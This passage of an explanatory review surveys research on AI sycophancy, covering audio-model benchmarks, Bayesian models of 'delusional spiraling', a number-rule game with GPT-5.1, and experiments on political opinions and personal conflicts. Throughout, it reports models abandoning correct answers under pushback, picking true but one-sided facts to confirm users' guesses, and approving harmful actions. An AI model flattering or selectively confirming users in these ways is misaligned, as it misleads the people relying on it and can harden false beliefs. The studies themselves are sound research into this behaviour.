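OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions. When it released GPT-5 that August, it said it had trained the model directly against sycophancy, and that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% of responses to prompts designed to provoke them. These figures come from the company's own tests, which provide little evidence about selective answers.

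Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score when an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, this one changes the trained model least. But developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. When the evidence is mixed, as it often is with food and health, it is unclear which answers to penalize.

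### Models that listen and look

Most research on sycophancy uses typed text. In *Hearing is Believing? Evaluating and Analyzing Audio Language Model Sycophancy with SYAUDIO*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) tested five models that take in sound directly. Their benchmark, SYAUDIO, has 4,319 multiple-choice questions about recordings, including music, everyday sounds, spoken arithmetic and moral scenarios. After a model answers a question, a simulated user rejects the answer, asks whether the model is sure, or suggests another option. In another version, the user includes an answer in the original question by asking the model to analyse "the provided audio about" that answer.

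The main measure is how often a model switches away from a correct answer. For three of the models, the researchers also compared text with speech on the arithmetic and moral questions.

| Form of the question and the user's pushback | Right answers abandoned: three-model average | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in text | 14.1% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Question in text, pushback spoken | 18.4% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
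| Question spoken, pushback in text | 18.5% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| Both spoken | 41.5% | 20.5% | 23.9% |

The average exaggerates the problem because of the third model, Qwen2-Audio, which abandoned 80% of its right answers when everything was spoken. It got only 31.5% of the moral questions right to begin with, when guessing would give 25%. Many of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, and abandoning those isn't necessarily flattery. Gemini and GPT-4o mini are better guides, and both abandoned right answers about six times as often in speech as in text.

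Even that comparison needs some caution. Many of the percentages for spoken pushback seem to come from a few dozen questions (79.59%, for instance, is 39 out of 49), while the tests with typed pushback used hundreds. The models also had to choose an option and could not give "unsure" as an answer. All of them are older than the voice systems now in use.

Yao and colleagues found that speaking rate made a modest difference in the two models they tested. The models abandoned right answers 4.8 percentage points less often when the user's pushback played at half speed than at normal speed, and 1.7 points more often when it played at one and a half times normal speed. About a fifth of the comparisons didn't fit this pattern. Background noise from a café or a forest had no consistent effect. Someone who speaks quickly might get a slightly more compliant assistant, but the wording of the question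 probably matters far more.

These models changed their answers most when the question presupposed a wrong one. On the questions about general sounds and music, Gemini abandoned a right answer about 9% of the time when the user tentatively suggested a different one. When the question presupposed the wrong answer, Gemini gave that answer on 40% to 46% of the items it had previously got right. Someone who asks "How long should I boil green potatoes to make them safe?" has likewise assumed that boiling works, and her question is also a narrow search. However, a user's description of a recording is often useful, and in ordinary use most people who describe one are not trying to mislead.

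Researchers have found the same tendency in models that process images and video. Yao and colleagues list several studies from 2025, including two on medical images and one on video. Another, by Pi and others, proposes a way to train models to resist sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite one of the medical studies, by Yuan and others, as evidence that sycophancy persists even in the most advanced systems. So if the cook holds a potato up to the camera and says that the green is only the light, her comment may still influence the assistant's answer.

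### Welcome answers and unwelcome ones

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning biased towards the conclusion a person wants. People often accept a welcome claim at once but look for flaws in an unwelcome one. Each flaw they find may be real, and the process rarely feels like wishful thinking to them.

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, of whom half supported capital punishment and half opposed it. Each student read about two supposed studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The experimenters varied which research method went with which result, so the same method supported some students' views and contradicted others'. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was more convincing and better conducted. They also reported that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original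 opinions.

Some of this is defensible, because a person with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as she would doubt a thermometer that showed her hot oven at room temperature. But the students also became more certain of their views, and two studies of similar quality that pointed in opposite directions gave neither side a reason to do so.

It is less clear whether people treat AI answers this way. In the chatbot groups of their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that people spent an average of 117 seconds reading replies that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading replies that did not. Agreeing replies received more thumbs-up per person (0.29 compared with 0.21) but also more thumbs-down (0.08 compared with 0.04), so the ratings do not clearly show favouritism. People had asked more questions that favoured their own side,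 so they may have had more agreeing replies to read and rate. The longer reading time also does not fit well with the idea that people check agreeing replies less carefully.

The second experiment offers a better clue, because people rated afterwards how biased their chatbot had been. Those whose chatbot opposed their views noticed the bias, but those whose chatbot supported their views rated it about as biased as a neutral one. People who don't notice that an assistant is biased towards their views have no reason to discount its agreement.

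Other results count against the idea that people simply accept whatever fits what they already think. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, participants followed the chatbot's correct answers more often than its wrong ones, even though the wrong ones were more tempting. But participants had little stake in questions such as the price of a bat and a ball, so the puzzles tested intuitions more than wishes. Leung and Urminsky also found that people changed their beliefs when they saw broader results, though the researchers expect this to work less well on politically divisive topics.

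A direct test would give people equally well-supported AI answers, some welcome and some unwelcome, and record how often they checked each kind. None of these experiments did that. The evidence that people accept welcome AI answers too easily is therefore weaker than the evidence that people ask questions slanted toward what they already think and that models shift their answers to agree.

### What memory and personalisation could add

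Many assistants can now remember earlier conversations, which could in principle strengthen all three stages. If the cook has often complained about fussy food-safety advice, the assistant may be able to predict which answer she would like even when she asks a neutral question, so careful wording would protect her less. The assistant could also choose arguments that have worked on her before, and she might check its answers less because it seems to know her.

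Most of the evidence is for the second stage, and most of it concerns single conversations. Yao and colleagues cite two studies that found sycophancy can build up over several turns. The theory allows for this because Shapira and colleagues count everything the user has said in a conversation as part of the prompt, and an opinion can emerge from it gradually. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen memory between conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

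The chatbots in both search studies had no memory of earlier sessions, so the studies can't show whether memory makes people's questions more one-sided. As for whether people accept answers, Yazan and colleagues found that an assistant that drew its analogies from a person's job and hobbies was less persuasive than a plain one. But that assistant was arguing against expert advice in an invented city. An assistant that remembers what someone believes and repeats it months later as an answer might have quite a different effect.

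## Can an agreeable assistant mislead a rational person?

In 2026 two teams of researchers worked out how an agreeable assistant would affect a user who is neither careless nor fond of being told she is right. She has no stake in the answer, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying her odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. If even she ends up certain of something false, telling real users to think harder won't be enough.

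### Asking three times

Suppose the cook starts at even odds that her potatoes are safe. She asks her speaker three times in slightly different words, and it says yes each time. She assumes that the speaker ignores her hopes and that each yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, as in the earlier example. If she also treats the replies as independent, her odds are:

(0.5/0.5) × (0.9/0.2)³ ≈ 91

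That is a credence of about 99%. But suppose her wording gave away her hope and swayed the speaker. The true likelihood ratio is then only 1.19, and her odds should be:

(0.5/0.5) × (0.95/0.8)³ ≈ 1.67

After three yeses, she should be about 63% confident. Her arithmetic was correct, but she was wrong about how the speaker answers, so she used the wrong ratio for each yes. Her odds were almost four times too high after one yes and 54 times too high after three. She would need 27 independent yeses from the swayed speaker to justify 99% confidence.

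The replies are unlikely to be independent, either. They come from the same model, and within one conversation the model also works from its earlier answers. If the second and third yes only repeat the first, they add no evidence, and her confidence should stay where the first yes put it, at 82% with the better speaker and 54% with the swayed one. So even a user who is right about the speaker's error rates can become too confident by counting the same answer three times.

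### Examples chosen to fit

An assistant can also mislead someone by its choice of examples, even when every example is genuine. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a matter of where the examples come from. A user has a hypothesis, *h\**, and tells the assistant about it in the hope of getting more evidence. A candid assistant ignores *h\** and draws its next example, *d*, from the world. A sycophantic one draws it from what the user's hypothesis predicts:

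candid: *d* comes from p(*d* | true process)

sycophantic: *d* comes from p(*d* | *h\**)

The user thinks the assistant is candid, so she updates in the same way in both cases.

Consider a game in which the assistant shows sets of three numbers that obey a hidden rule, and the user tries to guess the rule. Her guess is a narrow rule that allows 10 triples. The true rule allows 100, including those 10. If the narrow rule were true, each of its triples would have a 1 in 10 chance of coming up. Under the true rule, each has a 1 in 100 chance. A triple that fits the narrow rule therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by:

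(1/10) / (1/100) = 10

Three such triples take her from even odds to 1,000 to 1, or a credence of 99.9% in the wrong rule. A triple drawn at random from the true rule would have refuted her guess nine times in ten, and three random triples would all have fitted it only once in a thousand games. Her confidence would be justified if the triples were random, but the assistant picked them because they fitted her guess. If she had known this, she would have seen that a fitting triple was equally likely under either rule, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

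Every triple she saw obeyed the true rule, so checking the assistant's statements one by one would have turned up no errors.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such an assistant teaches a group of users nothing on average. The number game shows why. Suppose half the users state the narrow rule and half the broad one. Those who state the narrow rule see a triple that fits it, and their credence in it rises from 50% to 91%. Those who state the broad rule see a triple drawn from that rule, which refutes the narrow rule nine times in ten and otherwise takes them to 91% as well. The average credence in the narrow rule is then:

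(0.5 × 0.91) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91) ≈ 0.50

Average credence in the narrow rule is unchanged, although every user is now more confident in one rule or the other. If everyone had received random true examples, the average would have dropped to 9% after a single triple.

### The number game with real people

Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play a similar game online with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The game was adapted from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Everyone first saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them another set of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A tempting first guess, such as "each number goes up by two", is too narrow.

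The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its triples. If someone guessed "goes up by two", the chatbot might give 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which contradicts it. Both triples obey the true rule. The default chatbot received no instructions on how to choose triples.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
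| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default assistant | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but let it choose the examples. In this version, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the default assistant, a difference well beyond chance. The default assistant raised confidence by only about five points, while confidence in the random group fell sharply. Most people in the random group never found the rule either, but they did learn that their guess was wrong.

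Other comparisons are weaker. The groups with confirming and contradicting examples did not differ significantly in how often they found the rule. People with the default assistant did worse than those given contradicting examples, but the difference only just passed a one-sided test. Contradicting examples also helped less than random ones, which is odd. Perhaps 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but not "equal steps" or "rising even numbers", while a few random triples rule out several wrong ideas at once.

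More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming examples. Frustrated people may have been more likely to leave. But even if everyone who left the random group had failed, roughly a quarter of that group would still have found the rule, about four times the rate with the default assistant.

### Was it flattery, and was the puzzle fair?

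The default assistant may have chosen examples that fit the user's guess without any tendency to please. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models play a version of Wason's game alone. The models proposed triples, were told whether each obeyed the hidden rule, and revised their guesses. Even with no user to agree with, they mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. GPT-4o tested one triple that conflicted with its guess for every four that fitted, and found the rule in 11% of games. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) likewise found that models that mostly ran confirming tests were much less likely to succeed.

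A chatbot that handles its own hypotheses this way would presumably handle a user's the same way. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes, including training on human ratings and a tendency to read a request for help as a request for verification. The user is misled whatever the cause, but the remedy may differ. Penalising flattery would not necessarily fix a general habit of testing ideas badly. Jhaveri and colleagues gave models instructions developed for people, such as to try a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, and on average this raised the share of rules the models found from 42% to 56%.

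Confirming examples are also unusually unhelpful in this puzzle. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better described as a *positive test strategy*, which means checking cases where one expects a yes. This works badly in Wason's game because every case that fits the guess also fits the true rule, which is broader.

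In the reverse of the earlier example, the user guesses the broad rule, which 100 triples fit, but the true rule is the narrow one, which only 10 fit. An agreeable assistant that shows only genuine examples can show her only triples that fit the narrow rule. Each one multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by 10, so she soon discovers the truth. The assistant could prevent this only by making up examples.

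Positive testing is also often sensible outside the laboratory. *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) shows that it is close to optimal when each possible rule covers less than half of all cases. Many everyday categories meet this condition. Most foods aren't poisonous, for example, so someone who wants to know what makes food poisonous learns more from testing a suspect potato than from testing another harmless carrot. But this argument assumes that the answer to each test depends on the facts, and a sycophantic assistant's answers depend on them less.

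People in the experiment also couldn't propose their own triples. Wason's participants could in his original study, and 21 of 29 eventually found the rule. His rule was different and he allowed up to 45 minutes, so the rates aren't comparable. Still, those who got it right at the first attempt had tested 1.79 conflicting triples for every fitting one, compared with 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong. Users of a real assistant can ask for a counterexample, but people in the experiment had no natural opportunity to do so.

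### A hundred rounds of conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated much longer exchanges in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiraling" to mean that a user grows increasingly confident of something false during a conversation, as some real users reportedly have. In their example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. Vaccines are safe in the model, and the user starts out 50% confident that they are.

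Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her credence. At 70% confidence that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The assistant privately collects two observations. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. It reports one observation to her.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule.

In some rounds the assistant is impartial and reports one of its two observations at random. In the others it reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, inventing an observation if necessary. The sycophancy rate is the share of rounds of this second kind. The researchers tried eleven rates from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each.

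A naive user assumes the assistant is always impartial, so each report multiplies or divides her odds by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. If she starts at 50%, she needs 12 more reports against vaccines than for them to reach 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. That level of confidence requires odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹² is about 130. One reply can move her only from 50% to 60%. The model therefore describes people who return to the same subject repeatedly, and is of little use for understanding a cook who asks once and acts on the answer.

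With an impartial assistant, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was, they happened in half of conversations. No information from the world then reaches the user, so the opinion she happens to voice first determines what she ends up believing. An assistant that invented observations at random, without regard to her opinion, also misled some users, but fewer.

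It is unclear how sycophantic real assistants are on this scale. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough guide, based on tests by Fanous and others. Batista and Griffiths report that in the same tests, assistants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures how often an assistant picks the most flattering reply available, which is what the model requires.

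A person can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be misled if she is wrong about how her evidence came about, because the rule only determines how far she should change her beliefs given that assumption. The naive user can be misled in this way because she is mistaken about her source, even though she reasons rationally. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* therefore overstates what the rule guarantees when it describes an ideal Bayesian as someone who should by definition be immune to manipulation.

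### When the assistant tells only the truth

Developers can try to stop an assistant from inventing things, for example by having it retrieve documents and cite them. Chandra and colleagues modelled this with an assistant that reports only real observations but chooses which one to report. Spirals became much rarer, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate and were significantly more common than with an impartial assistant even at a rate of 0.1.

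The numbers in the model explain how the truth can mislead. Suppose the user has come to believe that vaccines are dangerous and keeps saying so. An impartial assistant would give her an observation against vaccines 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two observations points that way, which happens with probability:

1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64

Most of what she hears now supports the false belief, although all of it is true. Misleading her this way is easier when the assistant has more observations to choose from. With ten, it would find one against vaccines more than 99% of the time. A web search usually turns up more than two pages, so the simulation may understate the risk on this point.

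### When the user knows it may flatter her

Chandra and colleagues also gave the user a correct understanding of how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies. She doesn't know how often the assistant is sycophantic, so she estimates the rate from the conversation while she updates her belief about vaccines. If its reports nearly always support what she has just said, she becomes suspicious and discounts them.

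The cook can do something similar with her three yeses. If she thinks it equally likely that she has the better speaker or the swayed one, and treats the replies as independent, her likelihood ratio is:

(0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.95³) / (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³) ≈ 3.05

Her credence rises to about 75%, well below the 99% she would reach if she took the speaker at its word.

In the simulations, the informed user was misled far less often than the naive one. Even so, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial assistant when the sycophancy rate was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, they became less common because constant flattery is easy to notice. An assistant restricted to true statements was more dangerous to the informed user than one that invented things. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased selection of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

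These effects have to be small because an informed user's credences are calibrated, as long as her picture of the possible assistants is right. When she reaches 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, she is right about 99 times in 100. Even if she reached that confidence every time vaccines were dangerous, she could reach it in only about one in 99 of the cases where they were safe. So she can fall into a catastrophic spiral at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes charts consistent with this limit, with a scale that goes up to 0.015 for informed users and 0.6 for naive users.

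An agreeable assistant can mislead a rational person about half the time if she misunderstands it, but very rarely if she understands it. The paper's title does not separate these two results. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Understanding the assistant protects the user from being misled, but if it flatters her all the time, her belief stays near 50% and she learns almost nothing about vaccines.

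Real people may not be able to use a warning so well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Warned participants trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective, but they were about as sure as the unwarned group that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

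The experiment does not rule out a small benefit from warnings. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 standard deviations were too small to interest them, but in three of the four comparisons between an explicit warning and no label, the data were compatible with a slightly larger effect. The banner also told people much less than the informed user in the simulation knows, since it didn't explain how the chatbot chose its replies or how far to discount them. Whether someone was in the right in a quarrel is also partly a moral question, and the simulations don't cover moral questions.

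In the preprint *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that warnings would protect users but not the people they talk to afterwards. He adds a friend to the simulation, who talks with the user after the user has finished with the assistant. Informed users almost never became deluded, but their effect on the friend's beliefs was 85% to 95% as large as that of naive users. Konigsberg measures this effect by comparing the friend's final belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial assistant. Some of the effect may therefore be missing knowledge rather than false belief, because a user who sensibly ignored a flattering assistant and learned nothing has less truth to pass on.

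### Evidence from elsewhere

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model learns about vaccines only through the assistant. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends this line of modelling to an assistant that retrieves evidence from the internet and a user who enjoys flattery. This user's opinion can still settle into either of two states, one of them delusional.

We can estimate how much independent evidence it would take to change a naive user's mind in the original model. Suppose again that she firmly believes vaccines are dangerous and says so in every round. In every hundred rounds, a fully sycophantic assistant that reports only true observations gives her 64 reports against vaccines and 36 for them, a surplus of 28 against. An unbiased outside source would give her 60 for and 40 against, a surplus of 20 in favour. One outside observation per round slows her drift towards certainty,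 but it takes two to reverse it. If the assistant invents its reports, she needs more than five outside observations per round.

Someone who already thinks she knows the answer may not read that much material. But few people talk to an assistant about one subject for a hundred rounds, and on most subjects they already know something. According to PPC Land, the researchers note that users who start out more confident of the truth are less likely to spiral, although the pattern across the different assistants stays the same.

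False certainty also makes outside evidence less effective. Suppose that after her three yeses the cook looks up a food-safety page that is right about 95% of safe foods and 95% of unsafe ones, and it says her potatoes are not safe. This divides her odds that they are safe by 19. If she had correctly allowed for the speaker's sycophancy, her credence would fall from 63% to about 8%, and she would throw the potatoes away. If she had taken the yeses at face value, it would fall from 99% to only 83%, and she would probably eat them.

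## Do agreeable assistants harden people's opinions?

In simulations, an agreeable assistant can make a careful reasoner certain of something false by supporting whatever she has just said. Three large experiments tested for a similar effect in real people, and their results at first seem to conflict. In two of them, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot became more certain of their political opinions, or more certain that they had been right in a quarrel. In the third, the chatbot favoured whatever people were leaning towards, and they moved away from it.

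An opinion can harden by becoming more extreme or more certain. For example, someone who rates her support for gun control at 5 on a seven-point scale might move to 6, or she might stay at 5 but become more confident in that rating. Neither change is a mistake unless the assistant chose its arguments to suit her and she doesn't take that into account.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the method in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, chatted briefly with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. For some participants, the model had no special instructions. For others, the researchers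 had told it either to validate the person's view or to question it and suggest other perspectives. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats, so its ratings show how far answers drift without a discussion of gun control. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Chatbots told to agree made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also led more people to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Sharma and colleagues had found much the same with their search chatbots.

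The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separately tested two things an agreeable chatbot does. One version gave people facts that supported their side, while another validated them without giving any facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's opinions were, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the chat. As in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the facts could have misled people even if they were true.

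Accounts differ on what the disagreeable chatbots did. Rathje and colleagues write in their abstract that these chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain, and Hedrih reports the same. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) are more cautious in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, where they say that models explicitly told to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes and that standard models had no effect. The two accounts are compatible if the overall result did not appear in every experiment or on every topic. The finding about standard models deserves at least as much attention, since most people use those. Rathje and colleagues' paper had not been peer reviewed when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026.

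Other research suggests that disagreement can change people's opinions, though perhaps not everyone's. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed people's views shifted their opinions more than the other chatbots did, although people trusted it less. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports exploratory evidence that people with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot instructed to persuade them disagrees.

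### Who was in the right?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people's judgments of their own behaviour. They define *social sycophancy* as affirming a user's actions, perspectives or self-image. An assistant can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

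They first audited 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models. Each model received 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose writers were in the wrong according to a vote by readers, and 6,560 statements describing actions that might harm the writer or someone else. A language model then judged whether each reply explicitly approved of what the person had done or planned to do.

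On the Reddit posts, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) gives the example of someone who left their trash on the branches of a tree in a park with no bins. Readers said the writer should have taken it home, while models replied that leaving it there was perfectly reasonable. The models also approved of harmful actions 47% of the time.

The headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, is a difference in percentage points, though it is easy to read as a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* words it as "49 percent more likely". On the general requests, people approved of the action in 39% of cases, and a relative increase of 49% would bring that to only 58%. But Cheng and colleagues label each model with its difference from the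 human rate, even for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero. A relative increase over zero is impossible, so the labels must be percentage points. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reads the figure the same way and cites a top score of 94%, 55 points above the human rate. The average model therefore approved of the user's action in about 87% of cases on the general requests, which is much further above the human rate than most readers of the press coverage would have pictured.

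Other features of the audit make the gap look larger than it would in ordinary use. The human answers to the general requests came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts where readers had sided against the writer, and a second group of readers would surely have sided with a few of the writers. The rates also leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The median model seems to have given a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. If 47% of those verdicts were approvals, a typical model openly approved of about one harmful statement in ten. Cheng and colleagues report that the pattern holds when they also count implicit approval.

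They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The forum's readers had blamed the writer, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read one reply, which either affirmed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an agreeable or a less agreeable model. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

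| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, agreeable compared with less agreeable AI | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

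A whole point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for one conversation. Lee also reports that the share of people who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% in an exploratory measure. But people were still inclined to make peace. Judging by the percentages for the live chat, willingness to repair averaged about 4.9 with the less agreeable model and 4.4 with the agreeable one, both above the middle of the scale.

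Telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no difference. An agreeable friend might therefore do as much damage per reply as an agreeable chatbot, but the audit suggests that people agree less often. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were affected more, but the researchers measured this impression rather than assigning it, so other differences between participants may explain the result. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the agreeable model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which may help explain the effect.

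The experiments cannot show whether the agreeable assistant hardened people's views or the other one softened them, because no group rated the conflict without a chat. In the live chat, people's sense of being in the right averaged about 5.2 with the agreeable model and 4.1 with the other. Either model alone may have caused that whole difference, but probably the agreeable one raised people's ratings somewhat and the other lowered them.

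### Choices that moved the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions, drawn at random from thirty that economists often study. These included dividing $3 with a stranger, investing money for a year, estimating a tax bill, and saying how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Most decisions affected what the participant or someone else earned.

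After reading about each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They made some decisions immediately and others after talking with a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. The suggested opening message included their leaning, so the chatbot always had something to agree with. The baseline chatbot had instructions meant to make it resemble ChatGPT, so it was close to a *default assistant*, a model as its maker ships it. A second version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it. Half the chats used GPT-5.2 and half used GPT-4o.

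The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning and 38% opposed it. In all thirty tasks, it also agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised. Another language model counted these, and human raters who checked a random sample of conversations largely agreed with it.

To measure the effect on choices, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher answer with people who leaned towards a lower one. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.028 standard deviations apart. After talking with the baseline chatbot, those leaning up came down by 0.113 and those leaning down went up by 0.103, which left a gap of:

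1.028 − 0.113 − 0.103 = 0.812

The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth, which Conlon and Schwardmann call *depolarisation*. The estimates showed a smaller gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was at least weakly statistically significant in ten.

The figure of 0.22 standard deviations is somewhat too high, because three of the tasks offered only two options. If someone would already have chosen to cooperate with a partner, the only change she can make after a chat is to not cooperate, so even random wavering looks like depolarisation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with how certain people were about them, the effect fell to 0.13.

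The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%. With it, the gap between the groups' choices shrank by only 0.033 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from the gap with no chat at all. The difference between the two chatbots was well beyond chance, so sycophancy did affect people's choices.

Depolarisation is not always an improvement. There is no correct amount to give a stranger, and a chatbot that drew everyone towards the same figure would also shrink the gap between people's choices. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking with the baseline chatbot, and their certainty that they had chosen well was 0.14 standard deviations higher. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but reduced errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. It therefore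 tended to make people worse calibrated than the baseline chatbot did, even though it did not push their choices to extremes.

Conlon and Schwardmann had described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related subjects, most of whom did not expect these results. While 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, 82.3% wrongly expected it to drive choices further apart. Only six correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect.

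### How can a biased assistant reduce bias?

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot told people things they had overlooked. People tend to have already thought of the reasons on their own side, so a few opposing arguments can outweigh a larger number of familiar ones. For example, a cook who leans towards eating her green potatoes probably knows that peeling them helps and that throwing food away is wasteful. If her assistant repeats both points and adds that a bitter taste is a warning sign, two of its three arguments support her, but only the warning is new to her.

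They also suggest that people may discount the assistant's enthusiasm, as an employer discounts a glowing reference when every candidate has one. Another possibility is that a little agreement makes people more willing to listen to the objections that follow.

The accuracy gain fits all three explanations. The experiment does not distinguish between them, but it is evidence against some others. If people had moved away from their leanings because flattery annoyed them, more flattery should have moved them further, but it moved them less. If the cause had been extra time to think, the effect should have been larger in tasks where people took longer, but it wasn't.

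### Agreement without flattery

The studies more consistently suggest that an agreeable assistant influences people mainly through what it says about the subject, rather than through praise or warmth. In the political chats, one-sided facts moved opinions, while validation had little effect. In the thirty tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted shifts in people's choices better than agreement or flattery did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-sounding reply had no more effect on people's judgments than a neutral one with the same content. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions."

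Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and flattery separately to see how they affect trust. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. In half the conversations, the chatbot adopted the person's opinion and argued for it, and in the other half it kept presenting both sides. Within each half, the chatbot praised some people and stayed neutral with others.

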